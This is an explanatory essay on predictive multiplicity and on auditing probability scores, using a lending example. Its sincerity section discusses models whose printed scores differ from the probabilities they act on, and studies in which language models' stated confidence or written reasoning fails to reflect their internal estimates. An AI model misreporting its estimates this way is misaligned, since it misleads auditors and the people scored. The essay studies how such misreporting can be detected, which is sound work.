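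Reconcile always finished in 1 to 7 rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. Accuracy generally improved, and in nearly all cases the measured disagreement fell to zero, which means that nobody's two scores differed by more than 0.2. Alice's scores of 0.30 from model A and 0.10 from model B met this standard from the start.

Reconcile takes two models at a time, so a lender with ten has to process them in some order, and the order affects the result. On the income data, the final error was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. On the reoffending data, the order changed two measures of the remaining disagreement by more than 0.1. A lender that uses Reconcile to avoid picking a model arbitrarily therefore still has to decide arbitrarily which order to use.

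When Behzad and colleagues combined many models into one, simply averaging the models' scores beat Reconcile by 0.13 on the Brier score. Reconcile beat a majority vote and two kinds of random choice by 0.01 to 0.03. In a different test, the researchers replaced good models with random guesses. Two or three bad models were enough to ruin a majority vote, while Reconcile kept working until no good model was left.

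They also argue that Reconcile protects minorities, because a model that is accurate about a group can correct one that isn't. This worked in their experiments. Their theorem, however, covers only groups that make up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population, which is 97% with the settings they used.

### Agreement without reconciling

There is a mathematical reason for averaging to do well. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, start from an identity that links two models' disagreement to the accuracy of their average. If D is the average squared gap between the two models' scores, and B̄ is the Brier score of a model that averages them, then

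$$D=2\,(B_1+B_2-2\bar B) .$$

So if two models are equally accurate, their average is more accurate than either by D/4. Like Reconcile, this shows that two equally accurate models that disagree can't both be the best available, but averaging doesn't require any outcomes. On the new applicants, averaging would have given Alice 0.20, just low enough for a loan.

Eaton and colleagues use the identity to show when two teams that train models separately will nearly agree without reconciling their models. Suppose each team builds k models and fits the best weighted combination of them. The expected D is at most four times the improvement in accuracy from using 2k models instead of k. So if doubling the number of models would barely improve accuracy, the two teams' predictions must be close on average. This holds even if the models are inaccurate. Eaton and colleagues prove similar results for some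 other common methods. They suggest that their theory may help explain why 50 language models in a study by Gorecki and Hardt agreed more than random errors would predict.

These results are also about averages. If doubling the number of models would lower the Brier score by 0.001, D is at most 0.004. Two models could then differ by 0.20 on 1,000 of 10,000 applicants and agree exactly on the rest. Models A and B were that far apart before Reconcile.

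### Agreement is not truth

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people in Alice's group had recently missed a rent payment. Of those 200, 100 defaulted, compared with 40 of the other 800, so the real default rates were 50% and 5%. Neither model A nor model B uses rent payments, so they give everyone in the group 0.14 or 0.10, and there is no disagreement that Reconcile could use to find the error. Roth and colleagues accept this limit, writing that each correction brings a model closer to the truth but that the process may stop "well before truth is attained".

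*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) tests a modified version of Reconcile on sets of 25 good models. This version starts with the pairs of models that disagree most and keeps a correction only if it improves accuracy on held-out data. The table compares the corrected models with the originals. Disagreement is the share of people whose scores from two models differ by more than 0.05, averaged over all pairs. Local error is the average gap between a person's combined score and the outcomes of the 30 most similar people.

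| What the models predict | Fall in disagreement | Change in accuracy | Fall in local error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 99.7% | +0.3% | 5.1% |
| Reoffending within two years | 99.8% | −0.7% | 2.1% |
| Moving home | 90.5% | +1.0% | 1.3% |
| Length of commute | 96.1% | +2.6% | 1.6% |

Disagreement almost vanished, while the models' fit to the outcomes of similar people barely improved. Haghighat and colleagues conclude that removing disagreement doesn't necessarily remove an error that the models share. Their measure of local error is weak evidence for this because it favours extreme scores. If 30% of similar people have the outcome, a score of 0 gets a lower error than a score of 0.30. The method also creates some of the agreement directly, since it can move scores towards the average of the 25 models as well as towards the outcomes. But accuracy also hardly changed, which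 supports their conclusion.

### The same data and the same outcome

Reconcile can settle a dispute only if both parties accept the records. In lending, the records may not exist, because a lender that uses model A rejects all 1,000 people in Alice's group and never learns that 86% of them would have repaid. It could find out only by lending to some of them anyway.

Medical models are often built on data from different populations. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes three established scores for the risk of heart disease, each derived from different data. When researchers applied all three to a nationally representative sample, the advice on whether to take aspirin depended on which score was used for at least 60% of the patients who might receive it. Each score could be right on average for the population it came from, so doctors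 would have to agree on which population's outcomes to use before they could reconcile the scores.

The parties also have to agree on what they are predicting. If a model predicts arrests and its critics care about crimes, reconciling it with another model of arrests won't address their objection. Two lenders might also disagree about whether a payment that is 30 days late counts as a default.

Haghighat and colleagues also tried changing outcomes in the training data. One of their methods reverses a person's outcome when it contradicts a confident average prediction. Someone who repaid a loan after the models had given them a very high risk would then count as a defaulter. This may make the models more stable, but a person who wants to challenge a score has good reason to reject such data.

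### Kasey's objection

Suppose Reconcile has brought two models within one percentage point of each other for 99% of people, and Kasey is in the other 1%. Kasey wants an unambiguous prediction and has no reason to care that the models agree about nearly everyone else. Roth and colleagues take this objection from a question by the philosopher Konstantin Genin.

They reply that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability, but that few people can be in Kasey's position. An institution can therefore treat those people differently. It could refer them to a panel of experts or, if it is clear which outcome Kasey would prefer, use whichever prediction favours Kasey.

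Alice could easily be in this position. Suppose a third model takes rent into account and gives 0.50 to the 200 people who missed a payment, including Alice, and 0.05 to the other 800. Only the 200 have scores that differ from the corrected model A's by more than 0.10. They are 2% of the applicants, which is below the 5% that α allows, so Reconcile stops without changing anything, and Alice still has a score of 0.14 from model A and 0.50 from the third model.

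Giving Alice the benefit of the doubt would mean using the 0.14 and making the loan. But the lender has outcomes for 200 people like her, and half of them defaulted. If it gains $100 on each repaid loan and loses $300 on each default, it would lose $20,000 by lending to all 200. It would do better to lower α to 1%. Reconcile would then raise model A's score for these people to 0.50, and the lender would again deny Alice the loan. But by the formula for new applicants, an α of 1% takes 125 times as much data as an α of 5%. The benefit of the doubt seems most reasonable for groups too small for the lender to measure.

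The reply also depends on the number of models. The limit of 1% applies to each pair, and ten models make 45 pairs. In the worst case, each pair could disagree about different people, which would put 45% of the population in Kasey's position. The disagreements could also be concentrated in a minority, so that two models differ about half the members of a group that makes up 2% of the population.

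In practice, models may disagree much less than they do in the worst case. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the number of equally good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap. It also finds that knowing where the models disagree can help institutions decide how to handle the arbitrariness, which supports Roth and colleagues' idea of treating the cases where models disagree separately.

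Roth and colleagues also propose a way for outsiders to challenge a model without building a complete rival model. The owner attaches a set of outcome records to the model, and a challenger names any group of people. If the model's average error in that group, multiplied by the group's share of the population, is above a threshold, the owner has to correct the model. Adding random noise to the calculations lets the owner reuse the same records for a very large number of challenges without overfitting. Eight times as many records would roughly halve the threshold. But Alice could not challenge her own score this way, because one person's share of the population is far too small for the result to exceed the threshold.

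### The reference class problem at scale

Roth and Tolbert use these results to divide the reference class problem in two. The individual problem is the familiar one of deciding which group's default rate to use for Alice. The problem "at scale" would arise if two models matched the observed rates in every group anyone had thought to check, but gave very different scores to many people. An institution that used either model would then be making arbitrary decisions about a large part of the population.

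Roth and Tolbert argue that the second problem doesn't follow from the first, even though a model is a large collection of individual predictions. If two models disagree about many people, those people form a large reference class that nobody had checked. The observed rate in that class will not match the predictions of at least one of the models, and correcting that model makes it more accurate. A larger number of predictions therefore makes the second problem easier to deal with, although each prediction is as uncertain as before.

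Chang and colleagues present Reconcile as a solution to the reference class problem. They rely partly on Dawid's proof that any two valid sets of forecasts must eventually agree. Their claim seems too strong, because the proof concerns infinite sequences of cases and Reconcile makes only two models agree, and only about most people.

Part of the individual problem remains, as in the case of models C and D from the discussion of multicalibration. The two models give nearly identical scores to everyone except the 25 people who share Alice's occupation and postcode, to whom C gives 0.12 and D gives 0.28. These people are only 0.25% of the applicants, so Reconcile would normally leave this disagreement in place.

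Suppose the lender sets α low enough to include them and keeps ε at 0.10. Five of the 25 defaulted, a rate of 20%, so both models are wrong by 0.08 and Reconcile chooses arbitrarily which one to correct. If it corrects D, the scores become 0.12 and 0.20, and Alice gets the loan under either model. If it corrects C, they become 0.20 and 0.28, and she is still rejected under D. With four defaults instead of five, Reconcile would have lowered D's score to 0.16, and Alice would have gotten the loan under both models. With six, it would have raised C's score to 0.24, and she would have been rejected under both.

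## Auditing whether a model reports its probabilities honestly

Even after correcting its models as far as its records allow, a lender may be unable to check one borrower's score. It might settle for the weaker assurance that the score is the model's honest estimate. A score is sincere if it matches the probability that the model holds internally or acts on. A model doesn't need intentions to give an insincere score, since a bug in its code can cause one.

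### Sincerity and accuracy

A model can report its probability honestly even when that probability is inaccurate. A model built on records from a recession might compute 0.50 for people who now default at a rate of 30%, report 0.50, and reject them because of it. The 0.50 is too high, but the report is honest because the model used the same number to make its decision.

A model can also report calibrated probabilities that differ from the ones it uses to make decisions. In the earlier example of job losses, 1,000 borrowers default at a rate of 30% overall, but the rate is 70% among the 200 who have just lost their jobs and 20% among the other 800. Suppose a model computes 0.70 and 0.20 for these two groups but prints 0.30 for everyone. The printed scores are calibrated because they match the overall default rate. The lender's rule is to reject anyone above 0.20, which would reject every borrower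 if applied to the printed scores, but the model applies it to the unprinted ones and accepts the 800.

One score and one outcome can't show whether a model reported the probability it computed, and they rarely show whether the reported probability is accurate. Suppose the model prints a 0.30 probability that Alice will default, and she repays. She could have repaid whether the model computed 0.30 or computed 0.20 and printed 0.30 instead. Her repayment is also only weak evidence against the accuracy of 0.30. If the model prints 0 and she defaults, the score is certainly wrong, but the model may still have computed 0.

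### What outcome records can show

With many outcomes, an auditor can detect miscalibration but not its cause. If a model's scores are too high by 0.10 on average, the model may have computed good probabilities and inflated them, or computed bad ones and reported them unchanged, and the outcomes are the same in either case.

An auditor can better judge whether a model reports its probabilities honestly when the records include the model's decisions. Among the 1,000 people with a printed score of 0.30, the auditor can compare those the model accepts with those it rejects. If the decisions used no relevant information beyond the printed score, both groups should default at about the same rate. Here 20% of the accepted people and 70% of the rejected people default, so the decisions must depend on information that the printed score leaves out.

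This check has two practical problems. Like Reconcile, it needs outcomes for people the lender would normally reject. The gap could also have an innocent cause. For example, a loan officer who knows about the job losses might overrule the model, so the auditor has to confirm that the scores and the decisions come from the same system.

### Why the Brier score rewards sincere reports

Suppose a forecaster holds a probability q that Alice will default and states r. The squared gap will be (1 − r)² if she defaults and r² if she repays. By the forecaster's own reckoning, the expected score is

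$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2=q-2qr+r^2=(r-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on r, and the squared term is zero only when r equals q. Since a lower score is better, the forecaster does best by stating q. This calculation doesn't assume that Alice has a true probability, and it holds even if q is badly wrong.

Other scores lack this property. If the lender used the plain gap instead of its square, the expected score would be q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r. For q = 0.30, this equals 0.30 + 0.40r, which is lowest at r = 0, so the forecaster would get the best score by stating that Alice is certain to repay.

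The Brier score also penalises the model that hid the job losses. Its printed 0.30 gives an average score of 0.21 over the 1,000 people. Printing 0.70 and 0.20 would have given a better score, 0.17, even though both sets of probabilities are calibrated.

The Brier score gives only a weak incentive to avoid small misstatements, because shifting a reported probability by 0.05 away from the forecaster's actual estimate adds only 0.0025 to the expected score. A firm that earns a commission on every loan might accept that increase. The incentive also affects only a forecaster, or a training process, that is trying to lower the score. Some developers do train language models this way. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a Brier-score term to the reward for correct answers, because a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize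 a confident wrong answer more than a cautious one.

### Calibration measures can penalise honesty

Auditors often report a model's expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they group people by score, find the gap between each group's score and its observed rate, and average the gaps. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) examines whether measures of this kind are truthful, meaning that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can't expect a better result by reporting any others.

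*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that expected calibration error (ECE) is not truthful, meaning that a model can score better by misreporting its probabilities. Suppose people's true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and an honest model states each one to many decimal places. No two people share a score, so the observed rate at each score is 0 or 1, which differs from the score by at least 1/3. A model that gives everyone 0.5 has an error close to zero in a large sample. Sorting the scores into bands reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and the same bias towards uninformative scores affects every earlier calibration measure the paper examines.

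Their own measure avoids this. It picks a boundary c at random between 0 and 1 and divides N people into those who score below c and those who score at or above it. It adds up the differences between scores and outcomes in each part, squares the two sums and averages over all possible boundaries:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\frac{1}{N^2}\left(\Big(\sum_{i:\,r_i<c}(r_i-y_i)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{i:\,r_i\ge c}(r_i-y_i)\Big)^2\right)\right].$$

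Suppose 1,000 people each have a probability of 0.30, and error is measured as the squared difference between the model's probability and the fraction of people who have the outcome. A model that outputs 0.30 for everyone has an expected error of 0.00021, which comes entirely from chance in the outcomes. A model that outputs 0.35 has an expected error of 0.00271. For a single person, this measure is the Brier score.

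A model that reports its probabilities honestly never does worse on this measure than one that misstates them, but the two can tie. Suppose exactly 200 of the 1,000 borrowers have a probability of 0.70 and the rest have 0.20. A model that prints 0.30 for everyone then has the same expected error as one that prints the true probabilities. An auditor who cares about withheld information should therefore report the Brier score as well.

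The result also depends on the model scoring everyone before any outcomes arrive. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that when a forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, no measure that distinguishes calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones in large samples can be exactly truthful. However, they construct measures on which a forecaster gains almost nothing by misstating its probabilities, so the impossibility may matter little in practice.

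### Comparing forecasters on the same cases

*Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys theorems showing that passing a calibration test doesn't prove that forecasters know anything about what they are forecasting. An auditor can learn more by comparing two forecasters who score the same people.

One method is cross-calibration, which groups people by the pair of scores two models give them and checks the observed rate in each group. Suppose one model gives all 1,000 borrowers a 0.30 probability of default, while a rival gives 0.70 to the 200 who lost their jobs and 0.20 to the rest. If 70% of the first group and 20% of the second default, both models are calibrated on their own, since 30% default overall. But the first model's 0.30 is wrong for each group, while the rival's scores are right. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show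 that cross-calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration and apply such tests to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts.

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass cross-calibration in the long run, whatever the others do. When such a forecaster takes part, an uninformed one can pass only if the process generating the outcomes belongs to a set that is small in a technical sense. If no forecaster is informed, this guarantee doesn't apply, and two models may both pass while missing the same facts.

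Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, rank two forecasters by the probability each gave to what actually happened. If model A gave probability f to the whole record of outcomes and model B gave it g, then A's rank is

$$\frac{f}{f+g} .$$

Suppose model A gives each of ten borrowers a 0.30 probability of default, model B gives each of them 0.10, and three of them default. The probability of this record is 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.0022, under model A and about 0.0005 under model B. Model A's rank is then 0.82 and model B's is 0.18. If 30 of 100 such borrowers defaulted, the record would be nearly five million times as probable under model A as under model B.

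Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that this is essentially the only ranking that meets three conditions. It must not depend on who the forecasters are. If one forecaster is right and the other is wrong, it must be unlikely to rank the wrong one higher. And when their forecasts differ, each must have some chance of ranking higher. But the ranking only compares the forecasters, so the higher-ranked one can still be wrong. If a fair coin decides whether it rains, the ranking will eventually put a forecaster who always says 60% above one who always says 10%, although both are wrong.

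These comparisons test a model's knowledge, but an auditor can adapt them to test whether it reports its probabilities honestly, by comparing the scores it computes internally with the ones it prints for the same borrowers. If the internal scores are more accurate, the printed ones leave out some of the information in the internal ones.

### Tests that resist manipulation

Some tests also work with a single forecaster. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) requires the forecaster to submit a complete theory before any data arrive. The theory must give a probability for the next outcome after every possible history, whereas a calibration test uses only the forecasts made along the history that occurred.

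For each theory, the tester specifies a set of infinite sequences of outcomes that would refute it. The theory assigns this set a probability of zero, so a forecaster who submits the true theory will pass with probability one. But whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still refute the theory. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an uninformed forecaster has no method of choosing a theory, even at random, that would pass on every sequence. They also describe a version of the test that can reject a theory after finitely many outcomes.

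This guarantee means only that an uninformed forecaster could fail the test, not that failure is likely. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge this and add that a theory that passes need not be close to the truth. They don't confidently recommend the test. The more useful lesson for auditors may be to ask for forecasts about cases that haven't occurred, which requires being able to query the model.

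### Contracts that reveal who is informed

A lender could also offer terms that an informed adviser would accept and an uninformed one would refuse. Olszewski and Sandroni consider terms that pay the adviser but impose a larger penalty if the adviser's theory fails a test. With their test, an uninformed adviser who judges every choice by its worst possible result refuses the terms. A less pessimistic one might accept.

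Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, drop that assumption and define an expert as someone who can find out more. Suppose Alice is one of two types of borrower, one with a 1/4 probability of default and the other with a 3/4 probability, and the lender doesn't know which. An expert can pay $5 for a check that identifies her type correctly three times out of four. The lender offers an adviser $46 to name the less likely outcome, default or repayment, with a $100 penalty if that outcome occurs.

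An adviser who thinks both types equally likely and can't run the check has a 1/2 chance of paying the penalty, and so expects to lose $4. An expert with the same opinion runs the check, which cuts the chance to 3/8. The expected penalty is then $37.50 and the check costs $5, so the expert expects to gain $3.50. Experts with other starting opinions can also expect a gain, either by running the check or by skipping it.

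Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if experts can't learn anything more, no contract can distinguish them from uninformed advisers, because an uninformed adviser would accept any terms that every expert accepts. Even when experts can learn more, no contract deters uninformed advisers under every belief they might hold. Someone who is wrongly convinced that Alice is the safer type expects a penalty of only $25 and takes the $46. So although refusing this contract is evidence of ignorance, an adviser who accepts it may not be an expert. The method also assumes that advisers care only about their expected earnings, and that the lender knows roughly how much experts can learn and at what cost.

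Since a model doesn't earn money, a contract like this would test the firm that sells the model. The contract could show that the firm expects the model's predictions to be good, but not that the model reports the probabilities it computes.

### Confidence in an answer and a probability about a person

A language model's probability can describe either its confidence that an answer is correct or the chance of an outcome, and people often confuse the two. A model asked for the capital of Australia may answer "Canberra" with 90% confidence. That answer is already either right or wrong, and a better-informed model would be nearly certain. When asked about Alice's loan, even the best model with access to her file may have to give a probability of 0.30, because people with similar files have different outcomes.

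If the question is whether Alice will default, a model's confidence in its answer converts easily to a probability of default. Being 70% confident in the answer "no" means giving default a probability of 0.30. This differs from being confident that 0.30 is the right score, because a model could be certain that 30% of people with Alice's file default while being only 70% confident that Alice won't.

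In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) argue that standard benchmarks don't show this difference because each question has one correct answer. They built a software package, folktexts, that turns US census records into descriptions of people and prompts models to predict something the description leaves uncertain. The main task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, using ten facts such as age and occupation.

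They tested 17 language models on 160,000 people and obtained scores in two ways. They asked multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability the model gave each answer as its next word. They also asked numeric questions, in which the model had to state a probability. "Tuned" models in the table had extra training to follow instructions. The AUC, like the C statistic for patients, measures only how well the scores rank people, and guessing would give 0.5.

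| Model | ECE, choice | ECE, numeric | Brier, choice | Brier, numeric | AUC, choice | AUC, numeric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, not tuned | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

About 37% of the people were high earners, so a model that gave everyone a probability of 0.37 would have had a Brier score of 0.23. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o mini had a slightly worse score, although it ranked people well. XGBoost, a standard method that combines decision trees, had an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.13 after training on 1.5 million other census records.

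With multiple-choice questions, tuned models tended to give scores near 0 or 1, while untuned ones gave scores close to 0.5. Errors also differed between groups. In the worst case, a tuned Mixtral model's scores for Black people averaged 0.17 lower than its scores for Asian people who were equally likely to be high earners.

One model can give the same person two quite different scores depending on how it is asked, which matters for an audit of sincerity. In GPT-4o mini, the multiple-choice score was much worse calibrated than the number the model wrote, although it might seem more sincere because it comes from the model's calculations. Neither score is obviously the model's real estimate.

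These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses training to improve the scores of language models that predict patients' outcomes from hospital notes, partly by moving each patient's score towards the observed rate among patients with similar notes. For death within 30 days, the Brier score fell from 0.064 to 0.038, and the model also ranked patients slightly better.

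Improvements like this need to be compared with a baseline, such as the score from giving every patient the average rate. For stays of more than one day in intensive care, the adjustment improved the model's Brier score from 0.105 to 0.085. But another of the study's measures suggests that only about 3% of patients had such a stay. If so, the baseline would have scored about 0.03, and the adjusted model was probably still worse than that.

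### Reading a probability from inside a model

If a model's statements aren't enough to establish what probability it holds, an auditor might look inside it with a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. Sarfati and colleagues used probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a forecasting model that reads news articles, answers open-ended questions about future events and states its confidence in each answer.

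In one study, researchers collected 3,020 answers to test questions. The stated confidence was close to the actual accuracy below 0.5 but too high above it. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those with 0.75 were right 44% of the time. A probe trained to predict whether answers would be right had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence.

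The figures don't establish that the model had an accurate internal estimate of how doubtful its answers were and reported too much confidence anyway. The probe and the stated confidence were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758), so anyone with the outcome records could get a similar improvement by reading a stated 0.93 as 0.70. The stated numbers had not been corrected in this way when they were compared with the probe, which had already been trained on outcomes. When Sarfati and colleagues made this kind of correction to one model's stated confidence in a test on mathematics problems, it was slightly better calibrated than the probe.

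Two other language models provide better evidence that stated confidence omits information. Probes on both were far better calibrated than the stated numbers. On the larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also ranked answers better, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.691 for the stated numbers, and it kept an advantage after the researchers removed cases in which the model's reasoning revealed its stated probability. Relabelling the stated numbers could not produce that improvement in ranking, so the network must contain relevant information that its statements don't convey.

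### Belief or a good predictor

A probe can predict correctness without detecting the model's own estimate. The forecasting model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles contained the answer and 26% to 33% when they didn't, so a probe that detected only whether the articles contained the answer would predict correctness quite well. Probes also ranked answers about as well before the model began to reason as afterwards, so they may largely be detecting how easy the question is.

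A probe's reading should count as the model's own probability only if it changes with the evidence and helps explain what the model does. Sarfati and colleagues tested part of this by removing one news article at a time. In 460 cases, the stated probability moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it ordinarily varies. In this test and another that inserted a misleading article, the probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability 84% of the time.

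That is better evidence than calibration, because the researchers hadn't trained the probe to predict changes in the model's statements. But the probe's output and the model's statements could each depend separately on how much useful evidence the prompt contains. Some of the shifts may also be due to chance, since each stated probability was an average of only three answers. A more convincing test would change the internal quantity directly, keep the prompt the same, and check whether the model's statements and decisions change to match.

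The written reasoning is not a reliable guide either. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the forecasting model answer immediately, without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, its answer matched the one it usually gave with reasoning. Its stated confidence was almost unchanged. An auditor who reads a careful explanation for a probability of 0.30 therefore can't assume that the explanation produced the number.

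### Whether "probably" has a stable meaning

Models often express doubt in words instead of numbers, and their wording can mislead a reader even if their internal probabilities are well calibrated. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model with an internal confidence of 70% in each of 50 answers, 35 of which are right. The model is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but if it states every answer without expressing doubt, anyone who trusts it will be wrong 30% of the time without warning.

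Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges such as "I think" at least have a stable meaning for a given model. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers didn't contradict the sentence. They averaged these estimates for each hedge, testing 13 models on 11 sets of questions.

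Within one set of questions, the average confidence for a hedge predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Applying averages from one set to another raised the typical error to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. An auditor could therefore compile a rough dictionary of a model's hedges for loan applications, but shouldn't rely on it for medical questions.

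Most models seemed to rank their hedges similarly across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one model and from 0.86 to 0.39 for another. Readers could tell from a hedge that the model was less sure, but they often learned little more from which hedge it used.

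Their measure of internal confidence suits answers better than probabilities about people. If a model outputs "Alice's probability of default is 0.30" in all twenty responses, the method gives that sentence a confidence of 1. This shows that the probability is stable, but not that it is accurate or that the model acts on it.

### Consistency across related questions

An auditor can also check a model's answers against one another, often without knowing any outcomes. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures are visible only when several related answers are compared. For example, a model may change its answer when the user mentions an opinion, even though each answer looks reasonable alone. Alice's score shouldn't rise because a loan officer says they expect her to default, unless the officer's opinion is evidence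 about her.

The laws of probability supply further checks. Alice's chance of defaulting within one year can't exceed her chance of defaulting within two. Suppose a model gives her a 0.10 probability of losing her job, a 0.48 probability of default if she loses it and 0.08 if she keeps it. Her overall probability of default must then be

$$0.10\times 0.48+0.90\times 0.08=0.12 .$$

If the model states 0.30 instead, its four numbers for Alice are inconsistent with each other. The auditor can find this out on the day Alice applies, without waiting to see whether she repays.

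An auditor can also compare the probability a model states with the decisions it makes. Suppose the model is asked to maximise a lender's expected profit on a loan that earns $100 if Alice repays and loses $300 if she defaults. It should lend only if her probability of default is below 0.25, so if it states 0.30 and recommends the loan, its statement and its choice are inconsistent. By changing the stakes, the auditor can narrow down the probability implied by the model's choices. If it lends when a default would cost $300 but refuses when one would cost $900, the implied probability is between 0.10 and 0.25. This method uses de Finetti's idea of measuring a credence by bets, and it assumes that the model is maximising profit as instructed and not following some other rule.

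Pres and colleagues extend consistency to a model's descriptions of itself. If the description is that the model would reject every applicant above 0.20, an auditor can submit applications and check. Pres and colleagues propose training models to pass such checks and to give correct answers, because a model trained only for consistency could achieve it trivially, for example by giving everyone the same score. They also cite experiments in which training for consistency made models more likely to agree with users.

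A model can give inconsistent probabilities without being insincere. It may have no settled probability for Alice and produce a new one each time the question is reworded, as the two kinds of census question suggest. In that case, it would be wrong to say that the model holds 0.12 and reports 0.30. An insincere model could also give consistent answers and pass every check on them, if it adjusted all of its statements in a coordinated way.

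### Claims about a model and claims about one statement

An auditor can support several claims about a model as a whole. The auditor can use outcomes to check whether the model's stated scores were calibrated and how they compared with another model's on the same cases. Looking at outcomes and decisions together can show whether the model uses information that its scores omit. Repeated questions can show how often the model's statements conflict with one another or with its choices. These claims hold for the kinds of cases the auditor tested, and only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is auditing it.

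An audit can establish more about a single statement for some kinds of model than for others. With a logistic regression, an auditor who has the formula and Alice's file can recompute her score and check that the lender reported it correctly. This settles whether the report is honest, but not whether the score is accurate. A language model may have no single internal number to compare with its statement, but the auditor can still show that "0.30" conflicts with something else the model states or does about Alice. Finding no conflict shows only that the statement passed those checks. A probe's reading adds evidence, but what it shows depends on how well the probe worked on other cases.

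Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 of a model's statements at random, compares each with the model's choices and finds no conflicts. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of its statements conflict with its choices. Among 10,000 applicants, that still allows for about 30 such statements. The 0.3% is also a rate for the whole group, so it would be too low for Alice's score if conflicts are more common among people like her.

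## Grounds for contesting a prediction about oneself

Suppose model A gives Alice a 0.30 probability of default, the lender rejects her, and she wants the decision reversed. She needs a complaint that someone can check. She can't win by arguing that her true probability is 0.10, because nobody can observe it, and on several views it doesn't exist. She also can't learn much about her own case from an audit of thousands of the model's predictions.

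Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish contesting a decision from what computer scientists call recourse. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision and asks what to do before applying again, such as paying off another debt. Someone who contests a decision claims that it was wrong given their circumstances at the time. Researchers have written much more about recourse, mainly because contestation lacks a clear definition, according to Freiesleben and colleagues.

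### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Their definitions judge the lender by its own aims. As before, a normatively incorrect decision doesn't fit the outcome, and an epistemically incorrect one doesn't fit what the person's features warrant. Write r(x) for the probability of default given true features x. With the lender's cutoff, the epistemically correct decision is

$$\text{reject if } r(x)>0.20,\quad\text{otherwise lend.}$$

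A lender that uses a cutoff has already accepted that many of its rejections will be normatively incorrect. Of the 1,000 people to whom model A gives a 0.30 probability of default, 700 would repay. Alice can't get her rejection overturned by pointing out that she may be one of the 700, and she can't prove it unless she first gets a loan. A student accused of cheating is in a better position because the disputed event is in the past. Early drafts or a document's version history may show that the student wrote the essay.

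So Alice will usually have to argue that her features didn't warrant the rejection. She doesn't need to know her own chance to do this, because r(x) depends only on her features. But the definition assumes that r(x) has a value for every file, even one that nobody else shares.

She could also object on ethical grounds, for instance by arguing that a cutoff of 0.20 is too strict or that lenders shouldn't use postcodes. Freiesleben and colleagues set such objections aside to focus on whether the lender got its facts and probabilities right.

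### Why an explanation is not enough

Many researchers expect explanations of a model's behaviour to help people contest its decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example that seems to support them. They trained a decision tree on 800 German credit records and tested it on another 200. It rejected someone who asked for a credit of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger request to hurt an application, so the model appears to be wrong somewhere. (It was right about 68% of the test cases. Since 70% of the people in the data were good risks, accepting everyone would have done slightly better.)

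The explanation in this example is a counterfactual, a small change to the file that would have reversed the decision. It doesn't show whether the decision on the original file or the one on the changed file is wrong. Suppose each file contains only the person's probability of repaying, and a lender wants to accept only people whose probability is above 0.50. Its model doubles every number below 0.50, so someone at 0.20 gets a score of 0.40 and is rejected, while someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. The rejected applicant can fairly complain that two similar people should get the same decision. But both should have been rejected, and the lender's mistake was to accept the applicant at 0.26.

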